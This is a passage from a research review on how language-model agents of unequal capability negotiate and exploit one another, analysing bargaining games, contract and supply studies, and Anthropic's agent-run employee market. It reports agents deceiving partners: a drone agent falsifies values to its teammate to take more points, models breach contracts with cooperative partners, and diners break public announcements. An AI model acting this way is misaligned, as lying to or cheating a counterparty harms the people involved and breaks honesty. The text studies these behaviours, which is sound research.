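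At first the seller broke its own price floor in about a quarter of the negotiations. It stopped within 12 training steps, then learned to close more deals, though still at prices near cost. At about step 30 it began asking for the list price and questioning several buyers before settling on one. By step 72 it was getting 68 percent of the margin in completed deals, up from about 7 percent, and 97 percent of its deals were with the buyer with the largest budget.

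One test product had a cost of $18.75, a list price of $34.99 and a largest budget of $38.37. A deal at 68 percent of the margin between cost and list price would set the price at $29.79 and give the seller 56 percent of the surplus. In the earlier experiment, the same buyer model left an untrained seller only 16 percent, so most of its advantage seems to have depended on the seller being untrained.

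The comparison is not exact, because the seller could now choose among three buyers and the software forced each buyer to open at 25 to 30 percent of the list price. The buyers had also learned to bargain with a single seller and stayed frozen while this seller trained. The result shows the advantage of training last against a fixed opponent, but not what would happen if both sides kept training.

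### Narrow games and wider habits

The haggling games involve one product, one price and no future dealings, so lying about its budget cannot damage a buyer's reputation or lead the seller to refuse later trades. Piche and colleagues used games that allow retaliation, but these last only ten rounds and have two players. Duque and colleagues had earlier tested Advantage Alignment in a larger setting, an apple commons from Melting Pot in which five copies of the trained agent shared the map with two exploitative agents. The copies scored 1.63, on a scale where 1 is the score of an agent trained to exploit, and no other method scored above 0.94. Duque and colleagues chose the best of ten runs for this test, which favors the method if its results vary as much as they did with language models.

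With language models, the method has so far worked only in the Qwen-2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Ordinary training, by contrast, led to greed in all three model families.

Neither group tested whether training on these games changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. The new products, sellers and personas were all variations on the same negotiation, and the models were instructed to maximise their points or pay as little as possible. The greed may therefore depend on that instruction. There is some reason to expect the greed to spread, because in *The Memory Curse*, training Mistral-7B on examples from one public goods game made it more cooperative in games with different rules. A first test would compare the trained buyer with the untrained model when both are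 instructed to seek a fair price, or when both can help a partner without losing anything themselves.

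## Negotiation between language models of unequal capability

The trained buyer that took 84 percent of the surplus had practised on about 31,000 negotiations. Most studies of unequal negotiators instead pair general-purpose models that have instructions but no training on the game, so their results reflect how models negotiate after general training alone.

A weaker negotiator may get the smaller share of the gains, or it may get less than it would have from a partner of its own level. The first can happen without the second, because a capable partner may find a deal that is better for both sides and still keep most of the improvement.

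### Three games and their fair baselines

The conference paper *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games among over 30 models. In each game, agents divide a set of items, bargain over a treaty, or decide together which shared projects to fund. Zhang, Chen and their co-authors varied how capable the agents were, how many took part (up to ten) and how strongly their interests conflicted.

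They measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena and by the number of tokens it could use to reason before it acted. LMArena is a public website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Its ratings work as in chess, so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of comparisons against the lower-rated model.

The Princeton thesis *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* scores exploitation in the item and treaty games against the Nash bargaining solution. In an illustrative case with three items, the first agent values them at 6, 3 and 1, and the second values them at 2, 4 and 4.

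| First agent gets | Second agent gets | Payoffs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 6 and 8 | 48 |
| Items 1 and 2 | Item 3 | 9 and 4 | 36 |
| Item 2 | Items 1 and 3 | 3 and 6 | 18 |

The top row has the highest product, so it is the Nash solution. Suppose two weak agents would have agreed on the bottom row, but a stronger first agent gets the middle row instead. The total rises from 9 to 13, but the second agent's payoff falls from 6 to 4. If the two weak agents would have failed to agree, the second agent gains 4 from having a stronger partner. In both cases, the second agent gets 4 less than its fair payoff, so the deal counts as exploitation.

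The baseline for shared projects is Lindahl cost sharing, in which each party pays in proportion to how much it values a little more of the project. If a project costs 90 and one party values a little more of it twice as much as the other does, the first should pay 60 and the second 30. If the first party persuades the second to split the cost equally, it shifts 15 of its share onto the second, even though an equal split sounds fair.

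Across the three games, more capable agents captured more of the joint gains but also took more from weaker partners. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of frontier models at the time. Choosing a more capable agent may therefore leave someone worse off. Another version of the abstract of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* adds that the benefits of capability no longer rose steadily when competition was high.

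According to the conference paper, treaty bargaining was more stable under capability gaps than the other two games. The thesis, however, found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and "diplomatic accords", which seems to be its name for the treaty game. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the treaty outcomes were stable but unfair, so the treaty result is weak evidence that some kinds of negotiation protect the weaker side. In the thesis, agents funding shared projects struggled more with coordination when money was scarce than with exploitation. Its preliminary games with more than two agents suggest that a capable agent can keep or extend its advantage by forming coalitions.

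### Haggling over a fixed surplus

Stronger models also outperformed weaker ones in an earlier set of bargaining games. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), six models played each other and themselves. In one game, a seller values an object at 40 and a buyer at 60. Each model played 120 games in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller, while GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles.

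In another game, a proposer offers to split a sum, and both sides get nothing if they never agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83.35, apparently out of 100, when GPT-4.1 mini was the responder. The Nash solution would be an even split, so Gemini exploited GPT-4.1 mini by that baseline. But proposers had an advantage in general, and we can't tell from this figure alone how much of the gap came from the role. A better measure would subtract what GPT-4.1 mini conceded to a copy of itself.

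The same experiments suggest that a strong negotiator could gain by opening boldly against a partner that barely moves the price. In games between copies of one model, the opening offer closely predicted the final price, with rank correlations of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most final prices were also close to the opening offer. Sellers often opened at a round number such as 50, whatever their costs were. Ríos and colleagues did not test whether bold openings caused the gaps between models.

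Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the disadvantage in money in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Language models acted as buyers and sellers of real products, including cars and houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. The table covers 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and compares each pairing with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study, negotiating against itself.

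| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

By overpaying 2 percent, the GPT-3.5 buyer lost half of the discount that a stronger agent would have won. When a seller's revenue falls by 14 percent, its profit falls by a larger percentage because its costs stay the same. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive houses account for much of these changes.

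Zhu and colleagues use two strong agents as the baseline, so the table measures what a weak party would gain by upgrading its agent. It does not show whether GPT-3.5 would have done better against another GPT-3.5. They also ran a tournament between six Qwen2.5 models from the same developer and generation, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models got better deals in both roles.

Some of the weak agents' losses came from their own mistakes. GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model often agreed to prices above their budgets. Buyers with large budgets sometimes told the seller how much they had, against their instructions, and then paid more than the retail price.

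### A supply contract between unequal models

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies contract negotiations in which skill can increase the total value as well as affect how it is divided. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60. The two negotiate a quantity and a total payment over at most ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. Each side has a stated discount factor, so later agreements are worth less. The study covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with three capability tiers from each company.

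One part of the study paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table shows average profits before the cost of delay.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $777 | $655 | $1,432 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 | $1,493 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 | $1,504 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 | $1,534 |

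Replacing one GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 raised the total surplus by 4 or 5 percent, but the remaining GPT-5-mini earned 14 percent less as a buyer and 12 percent less as a seller than with an equal partner. As a seller it still kept 48 percent of the surplus, so an almost even split does not rule out a loss. Deals also closed faster when GPT-5.2 was buying, which would offset some of the seller's loss if delay makes a deal less valuable.

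The weaker side had little room to gain, because two copies of GPT-5-mini already achieved 94 percent of the highest possible total. A better partner could add at most 6 points, which is less than the shift in shares of 7 points when GPT-5-mini was buying and 10 when it was selling. A much weaker model might have more to gain from a capable partner. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini achieved only 85 percent, and in 36 percent of their deals one side agreed to lose money. Those losses reflect poor judgement rather than exploitation by a stronger agent, since both sides were equally capable.

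#### Differences between companies

Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider predicts who captures the surplus more reliably than the model's capability rank does. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer averaged 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures describe how a model behaves as buyer and as seller, but they cannot show that one model beats another, because every dollar the buyer gains is lost by a copy of the same model.

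Pairing the three companies' top models gives better evidence. Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller, getting 27 percent of the surplus on average, while Gemini-3-Pro got 48 percent as a seller and 67 percent as a buyer.

A negotiator that gets the smaller share can still earn more than it would with an equal partner, as Qwen3-Max did when selling. It earned only $131 selling to a copy of itself, because the copy took 91 percent of the surplus. It earned $467 selling to GPT-5.2 and $315 selling to Gemini-3-Pro, although both buyers took the larger share. As a buyer, Qwen3-Max did much worse against the other companies' models than against itself.

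Averaging each model's profit over both roles removes this effect. The next table does this using Liang and Xu's profit figures.

| Model | Partner | Average profit with a copy of itself | Average profit with this partner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $716 | $621 | −13% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Pro | $767 | $701 | −9% |
| Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | $768 | $693 | −10% |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | $768 | $636 | −17% |

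In every pairing, one model did worse than it would have against itself, and its partner did better. The models also ranked consistently, with Gemini-3-Pro ahead of GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 ahead of both Qwen3-Max and GPT-5-mini. Differences in bargaining skill between the top models would likely produce this order, so the contrast between provider and capability is less sharp than it first appears.

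### Games, models or the measure of capability

The findings disagree partly because they come from different games. When agents negotiate only a price, their combined gain depends only on whether they reach a deal, so a better price for the stronger agent is a worse one for its partner. When they can also choose quantities or trade items that they value differently, a stronger agent may increase the combined gain. But the weaker agent still lost in the GPT-5 pairings, so this is not enough to protect it.

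The models also differ, though less than the headlines suggest. In the experiments by Ríos and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller and a poor buyer. Liang and Xu similarly found that models' performance depended on their role. A Gemini Pro model was the best all-round bargainer in both studies. The same data can therefore show both dominance by one strong model and a large effect of provider.

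How each study measures capability probably matters most. Liang and Xu rank a model by its place in its own company's range, so all three top models count as equally capable. Zhang, Chen and their co-authors use a rating that compares models across companies. If Gemini-3-Pro was the more capable model, its advantage would count as an effect of capability under the second measure but as an effect of its developer, Google, under the first. Liang and Xu also never paired a lower-tier model from one company with a top model from another, which would separate the two explanations.

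Their estimate that capability accounts for only 8 percent of the explained variation in the buyer's share has a similar weakness, because it comes from games between copies of the same model. Capability rose equally on both sides, so neither had an advantage to use. The stated discount factors accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation, but all the factors combined explained only 15 percent of the total variation.

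*What is LMArena actually measuring* raises the possibility that LMArena's public ratings reward persuasiveness more than intelligence. Persuasiveness is useful in a negotiation, so a link between these ratings and bargaining profits might be only weak evidence that reasoning or general knowledge helps. General benchmarks can also mislead. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini score similarly on them, but Ríos and colleagues found a large gap between the two models in bargaining.

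*SidConArena* (2026), a test based on a trading game, likewise finds that a recent, generally capable model can bargain poorly. Models that earned moderate amounts against copies of themselves sometimes did well against other models, perhaps because they bargained more assertively. Neither a model's general score nor its results against itself reliably predicts how much it will take from a weaker partner.

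### Extra time to reason

Giving one agent a larger reasoning budget creates a cleaner capability gap, because the two agents can otherwise be the same model. In the conference paper, more reasoning did not reliably improve bargaining results.

Liang and Xu found a similar result when they ran GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high effort. Higher effort shortened the negotiations and so reduced the loss from delay, but neither the total before that loss nor the buyer's share changed significantly. Both sides seem to have had the same effort in each run, so the results show the effect of a shared level of reasoning rather than a gap between the two sides.

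In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), players claim items from a table and lose out when both claim the same ones. The 120-billion-parameter version of the open model GPT-oss earned more than the 20-billion version and raised the combined payoff. More reasoning improved neither individual nor combined payoffs.

Reasoning may still protect a model from bad mistakes. Almost all the loss-making contracts in the supply study involved the two models that do not reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. They were also the oldest models in the test, so age could explain some of the difference. Further reasoning may add so little because it helps a model check its own profit but does not reveal the lowest price its partner would accept.

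### Breaking a deal that the other side keeps

Newer models can also gain by breaking agreements. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) let agents sign contracts and then decide whether to honour them. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol earned more than a program built to contract rationally, but they did so by breaking contracts with a cooperative customer in up to 42 percent of games. In one case, Claude Opus 5 stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

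A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 percent of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56 percent of suppliers'. Making contracts easier to fulfil did not make the models more reliable. They were hard to exploit because they breached in response to a breach in at least 89 percent of the relevant games.

The cooperative partner was not necessarily less capable, so this does not directly test how strong models treat weak ones. It does show that after general training, some models will break a profitable agreement with a partner that is keeping it. A partner that could not detect or respond to a breach would presumably do worse.

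### Agents that trade for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100, let agents buy and sell their belongings for them in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then made all the deals in the company's messaging system without checking back with them.

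Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People did not know which run would decide the real exchanges until they had answered a survey. It was an all-Opus run, so nobody lost money by having the weaker agent.

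People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

People with the weaker agent got worse prices when trading with the stronger agent than with an equal one. A person with a Haiku buyer paid an estimated $2.68 more to an Opus seller than to a Haiku seller, and a person with a Haiku seller received an estimated $2.45 less from an Opus buyer than from a Haiku buyer. Anthropic randomised who got which model but not which deals took place, so these figures may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if Opus agents found better trading opportunities.

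#### Whether the losing side noticed

The survey found little difference in how people rated deals made by Opus and Haiku agents. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint, the average fairness rating was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Satisfaction with individual deals was slightly higher for Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku.

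This is evidence that the disadvantage was hard to see, but it doesn't show that no one could see it. With only 28 people, a 17 to 11 split is consistent with either no preference or a fairly strong one. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If the parties were the buyer and the seller, complaints from Haiku users in the two roles could cancel out. People may also have cared more about which objects they received than about two or three dollars. Someone whose agent sold a bike for $38 had no reason to suspect that it could have sold for $65 unless they compared the runs.

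People also could not make up for a weaker agent by telling it to bargain hard. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from higher initial asking prices.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which employees in six offices traded books through AI agents, gave a similar result. Anthropic repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. The markets fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

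*Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it sends its own agents into this kind of bargaining.

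## Unequal information and misplaced trust between agents

In Anthropic's market, people with the weaker agent could not easily see what it was costing them. Agents can also lack information while they bargain, even if both sides use the same model. One side may know the other's limits or be the only one able to check a claim.

### A supplier that knows its customer's limits

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* includes a negotiation in which the researchers gave one side more information step by step. A supplier and a purchaser exchange prices for up to ten rounds and make a deal when their prices match. The supplier knows its own cost, and the purchaser knows the most it will pay. Each side aims to reach a deal and to get the best price it can.

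The researchers ran two versions, both with a surplus of 80. In version A, the cost is 40 and the purchaser's ceiling is 120. In version B, the cost is 70 and the ceiling is 150. They ran each version three times at each of four levels of information.

| Level | What the supplier knows about the purchaser |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Weak | A hint that it needs the product urgently |
| Moderate | For certain, that the need is urgent and that it has no other supplier |
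| High | All of this, and its ceiling |

The supplier took its largest share of the surplus when it knew the ceiling, with 56 percent in version A and 68 percent in version B. These shares correspond to prices of about 85 and 124, compared with 80 and 110 for an even split. Less precise information had no consistent effect. The hint of urgency slightly lowered the supplier's share in version A and raised it in version B. At the moderate level of version B, the deal rate fell to almost zero, meaning at most one deal in three runs.

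If neither side loses anything when a negotiation fails, the Nash bargaining solution is an even split. By that baseline, the fully informed supplier exploited the purchaser slightly in version A and more clearly in version B. But an urgent purchaser presumably loses something by going without the product, and the Nash price rises by half of that loss. The price of 85 in version A would be fair if the loss were 10, and the price of 124 in version B would be fair if it were about 29. The researchers described the urgency in words but gave it no numerical value, so we can't tell from the prices alone whether the supplier took more than its fair share.

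Three runs per level are also very few. The published record of deals covers eight numbered groups of runs but does not show which level each group belongs to. The main text describes only the supplier's knowledge as changing, but the appendix gives the purchaser a somewhat different situation at each level, which may have affected how it bargained.

### How partial knowledge can prevent a deal

At the moderate level, the supplier knew that the purchaser had no alternatives but not how much it could pay. The researchers describe a supplier that opens with a very high price and concedes little, while the purchaser pretends to have alternatives. The supplier can then mistake a genuine refusal for a bluff and hold its price until the ten rounds run out.

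A simplified calculation, which does not come from the experiment, shows why knowing more can make a deal less likely. A supplier with a cost of 70 makes one final offer. It believes that the purchaser's ceiling is equally likely to lie anywhere between 70 and some upper limit H. An offer of p earns p − 70 if the purchaser accepts, which happens with probability (H − p)/(H − 70). The best offer is therefore

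p = (H + 70)/2.

If H is 200, the supplier asks for 135, and a purchaser with a ceiling of 150 accepts. If the supplier learns that the purchaser's need is urgent and raises H to 260, it asks for 165, and the same purchaser has to refuse. A supplier that knows the ceiling asks for just under 150 and makes the sale. The news was true, but it led the supplier to ask for too much because the purchaser's need was greater than its budget.

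The evidence that this happened is weak. Version B is version A with 30 added to both the cost and the ceiling, yet the researchers report a collapse only in version B. If moderate knowledge generally prevented deals, version A should have collapsed too.

### Having information and using it

Even the best-informed supplier left much of the surplus unclaimed. In version A, it knew that the purchaser could pay 120 but settled for about 85. It may have bargained badly, the purchaser may have resisted well, or the aim of reaching a deal may have made the supplier cautious. When two language models bargain with each other, the final price is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

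In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one of the two models with a program. Their test, TERMS-Bench, gives the program a hidden limit price, a degree of urgency and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The program's rules stay the same for every model, so the researchers can calculate a near-ideal strategy against it. In some versions, the program's messages reflect its true stance, and in others they reveal little. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations.

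The leading models closed nearly every possible deal, but they differed in how much of the surplus they won, how they used the program's verbal cues and how accurately they judged its hidden traits. A high deal rate can therefore hide large differences in how well models read a partner and profit from doing so.

TERMS-Bench can also supply the information that a model lacks. The model plays once with only its own guesses, once with the exact probabilities of the program's hidden traits, and once with the traits themselves. As an invented example, suppose it wins 45, 48 and 52 percent of the surplus in these conditions, and the calculated strategy wins 70 percent. Poor inference accounts for 3 points of the shortfall, the remaining uncertainty for 4, and failure to use what it knows for 18. Zhang and colleagues also allow for the figure for poor inference to be negative, which would mean that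 the model earned less with the correct probabilities than with its own guesses.

The distinction matters for a weaker partner that cannot keep its data private. Access to that partner's budget makes a model much more dangerous if it bargains well but guesses badly, but changes little if the model mainly struggles to use what it knows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, for example, a count of past outcomes did not help a naive learner.

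The kind of information probably explains much of the difference between such results and the supplier's gains. A supplier that knows the purchaser's ceiling is 120 can aim for that price with almost no inference, but it has to work out what urgency or an aggressive tone implies about price. Instructions and the number of rounds could also matter, since a supplier under pressure to reach a deal may give up some of its advantage as time runs out. The supplier experiment cannot isolate the effect of the ceiling, because the supplier that knew it also knew about the purchaser's urgency and lack of alternatives. A better test would reveal only the ceiling, in both short and long negotiations.

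### False reports to a partner that cannot check them

An agent with better information can also profit by misreporting it. In another experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, two simulated drones explore a grid whose cells are worth between −1 and 2 points. In each round, a coordinator sends four target cells to the first drone, which can see the whole map. The first drone reports the targets and their values to the second, which sees nothing else. The second drone chooses before the first, which then picks from the remaining cells. Each drone aims to maximise the team's score and, after that, its own.

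The first drone misreported 72 of 128 values over eight runs of four rounds each. It did so in every run, most often by swapping 1s and 2s. In one round, the cells were worth 2, 1, 0 and −1. The first drone reported the best cell as worth 0 and the second-best as worth 2. The second drone went to the second-best cell, leaving the best one for the first drone.

In the run that the researchers print in full, this happened in all four rounds, so the first drone collected 8 points and the second 4. Honest reports would probably have reversed those totals. The table shows the expected points per round in that run. The first and last rows are calculations that assume each drone takes the best cell it knows of.

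| Reports to the second drone | First drone | Second drone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| False, as in the printed run | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| None, so it chooses at random | 1.75 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

The false reports did not lower the team's total score, so they were consistent with both of the first drone's aims. The first drone exploited its partner by taking a point in every round that the partner would have earned under honest reports. As with extortion, the partner still earned more by acting on the reports than it would have by ignoring them. A partner that learned from its results might do better by discounting only the highest reported values, but the first drone could then change how it lied.

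The second drone had to rely on its partner, but agents may also defer when they have the evidence to judge for themselves. In a medical exercise in the same study, five agents considered a case of severe pneumonia one after another. The third recommended a single antibiotic, although the guidelines call for a combination. The last two agents rejected this advice in all ten runs that made no mention of authority. When the researchers presented the third agent as an authority, the last two followed its advice in all ten runs, despite a warning that it might be wrong. The agents had no conflicting interests, so this was a shared mistake rather than exploitation, but a selfish agent might get the same deference by claiming to be an expert.

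### One Llama agent among four Claude agents

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied agents that could check each other's promises against their actions. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan and then publicly announced a move in turn. After all the announcements, each agent chose its actual move. The agents then saw all the moves and payoffs and rated how far they trusted each other. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, and each combination of models played 20 times.

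The largest losses for a single Llama agent came in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If k of the other four order the expensive dish, a diner earns

3 − 1.2k with the cheap dish, and 6.8 − 1.2k with the expensive one.

A diner always earns 3.8 more by ordering the expensive dish, because the others pay most of its extra cost. But if all five order it, each earns 2, compared with 3 if all five order the cheap one.

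The table shows average payoffs per round when one agent differed from the other four and announced first.

| Group | Single agent | Each of the other four | Announcements that the four broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 14% |
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 79% |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 85% |
| One GPT, four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 88% |
| One Claude, four GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 | 66% |
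| One GPT, four Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10% |

Claude and GPT had no payoff gap because both ordered the expensive dish in every round. At first they usually announced the cheap one, but by the fourth round they announced their real choice. Neither exploited the other, but they didn't cooperate either. Groups of five Llama agents did much better, earning 2.99 each.

#### Whether Llama was too trusting

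According to Shi and colleagues, Llama loses because it treats announcements as commitments and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while Claude and GPT order the expensive dish whatever Llama says. More information would not protect such an agent, because it would trust the extra announcements too. When Llama announced last, after hearing the other four, it did even worse, earning −0.10 among Claude agents and 0.23 among GPT agents.

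Their detailed results fit this account poorly. The rules produce payoffs of 0.02 and 2.62 if the Claude agents always order the expensive dish and Llama orders the cheap one in about 52 percent of rounds. Since the Claude agents broke only 14 percent of their announcements, they must usually have announced the expensive dish. Llama therefore chose the cheap dish about half the time even though its partners mostly told the truth. It lost less among GPT agents, which broke 79 percent of their announcements. It did not seem to trust those agents much, rating them below 2 on average on a scale from 1 to 5.

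A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever the others announce. In all-Llama groups, the agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. That habit works well among copies of Llama but badly among agents that always order the expensive dish. A direct test would pair Llama with four scripted diners that always order the expensive dish, and vary only what those diners announce.

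Announcing last is also a weak test of whether information protects Llama, because every agent sees all the announcements before it orders. Better evidence is that the gap lasted all ten rounds, even though Llama saw everyone's orders and payoffs after each one. Llama had the information it needed to protect itself but did not act on it consistently.

Each time Llama ordered the cheap dish, its own payoff fell by 3.8 and each partner's rose by 1.2. Compared with the 2 that everyone earns when all order the expensive dish, the Claude agents gained 0.62 a round at Llama's expense. But they also ordered the expensive dish when playing among themselves, so the result does not show that they singled out a weaker partner. Llama could have earned 2 in any round by ordering the expensive dish too.

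#### Where the pattern breaks down

The result reversed when two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, which neither explanation predicts. The Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT agents 1.53. A diner that orders the cheap dish cannot earn more than 3, so the Llama agents must often have ordered the expensive dish while GPT agents ordered the cheap one.

Another of the games, El Farol Bar, produced a large earnings gap without exploitation. An agent that goes to the bar earns 10 if fewer than half the group go and −5 otherwise, while an agent that stays home earns 0. One Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 7.40 a round, while the Llama agents earned 0.04 each. Llama agents had earned 0.01 in all-Llama groups, where they almost always stayed home, so Claude's success did not reduce their earnings. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in this game as minimal, but their detailed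 results include several of about 7 or more.

They limit their conclusions to three models, six games, groups of five, and ten rounds, and warn against using their figures as estimates of deception in deployed systems. They expect lasting losses mainly in games like the Diner's Dilemma, where one agent's cooperation directly benefits those that do not cooperate. In their public goods game, the gaps never exceeded 0.45. They recommend testing the actual combination of models before deploying it.
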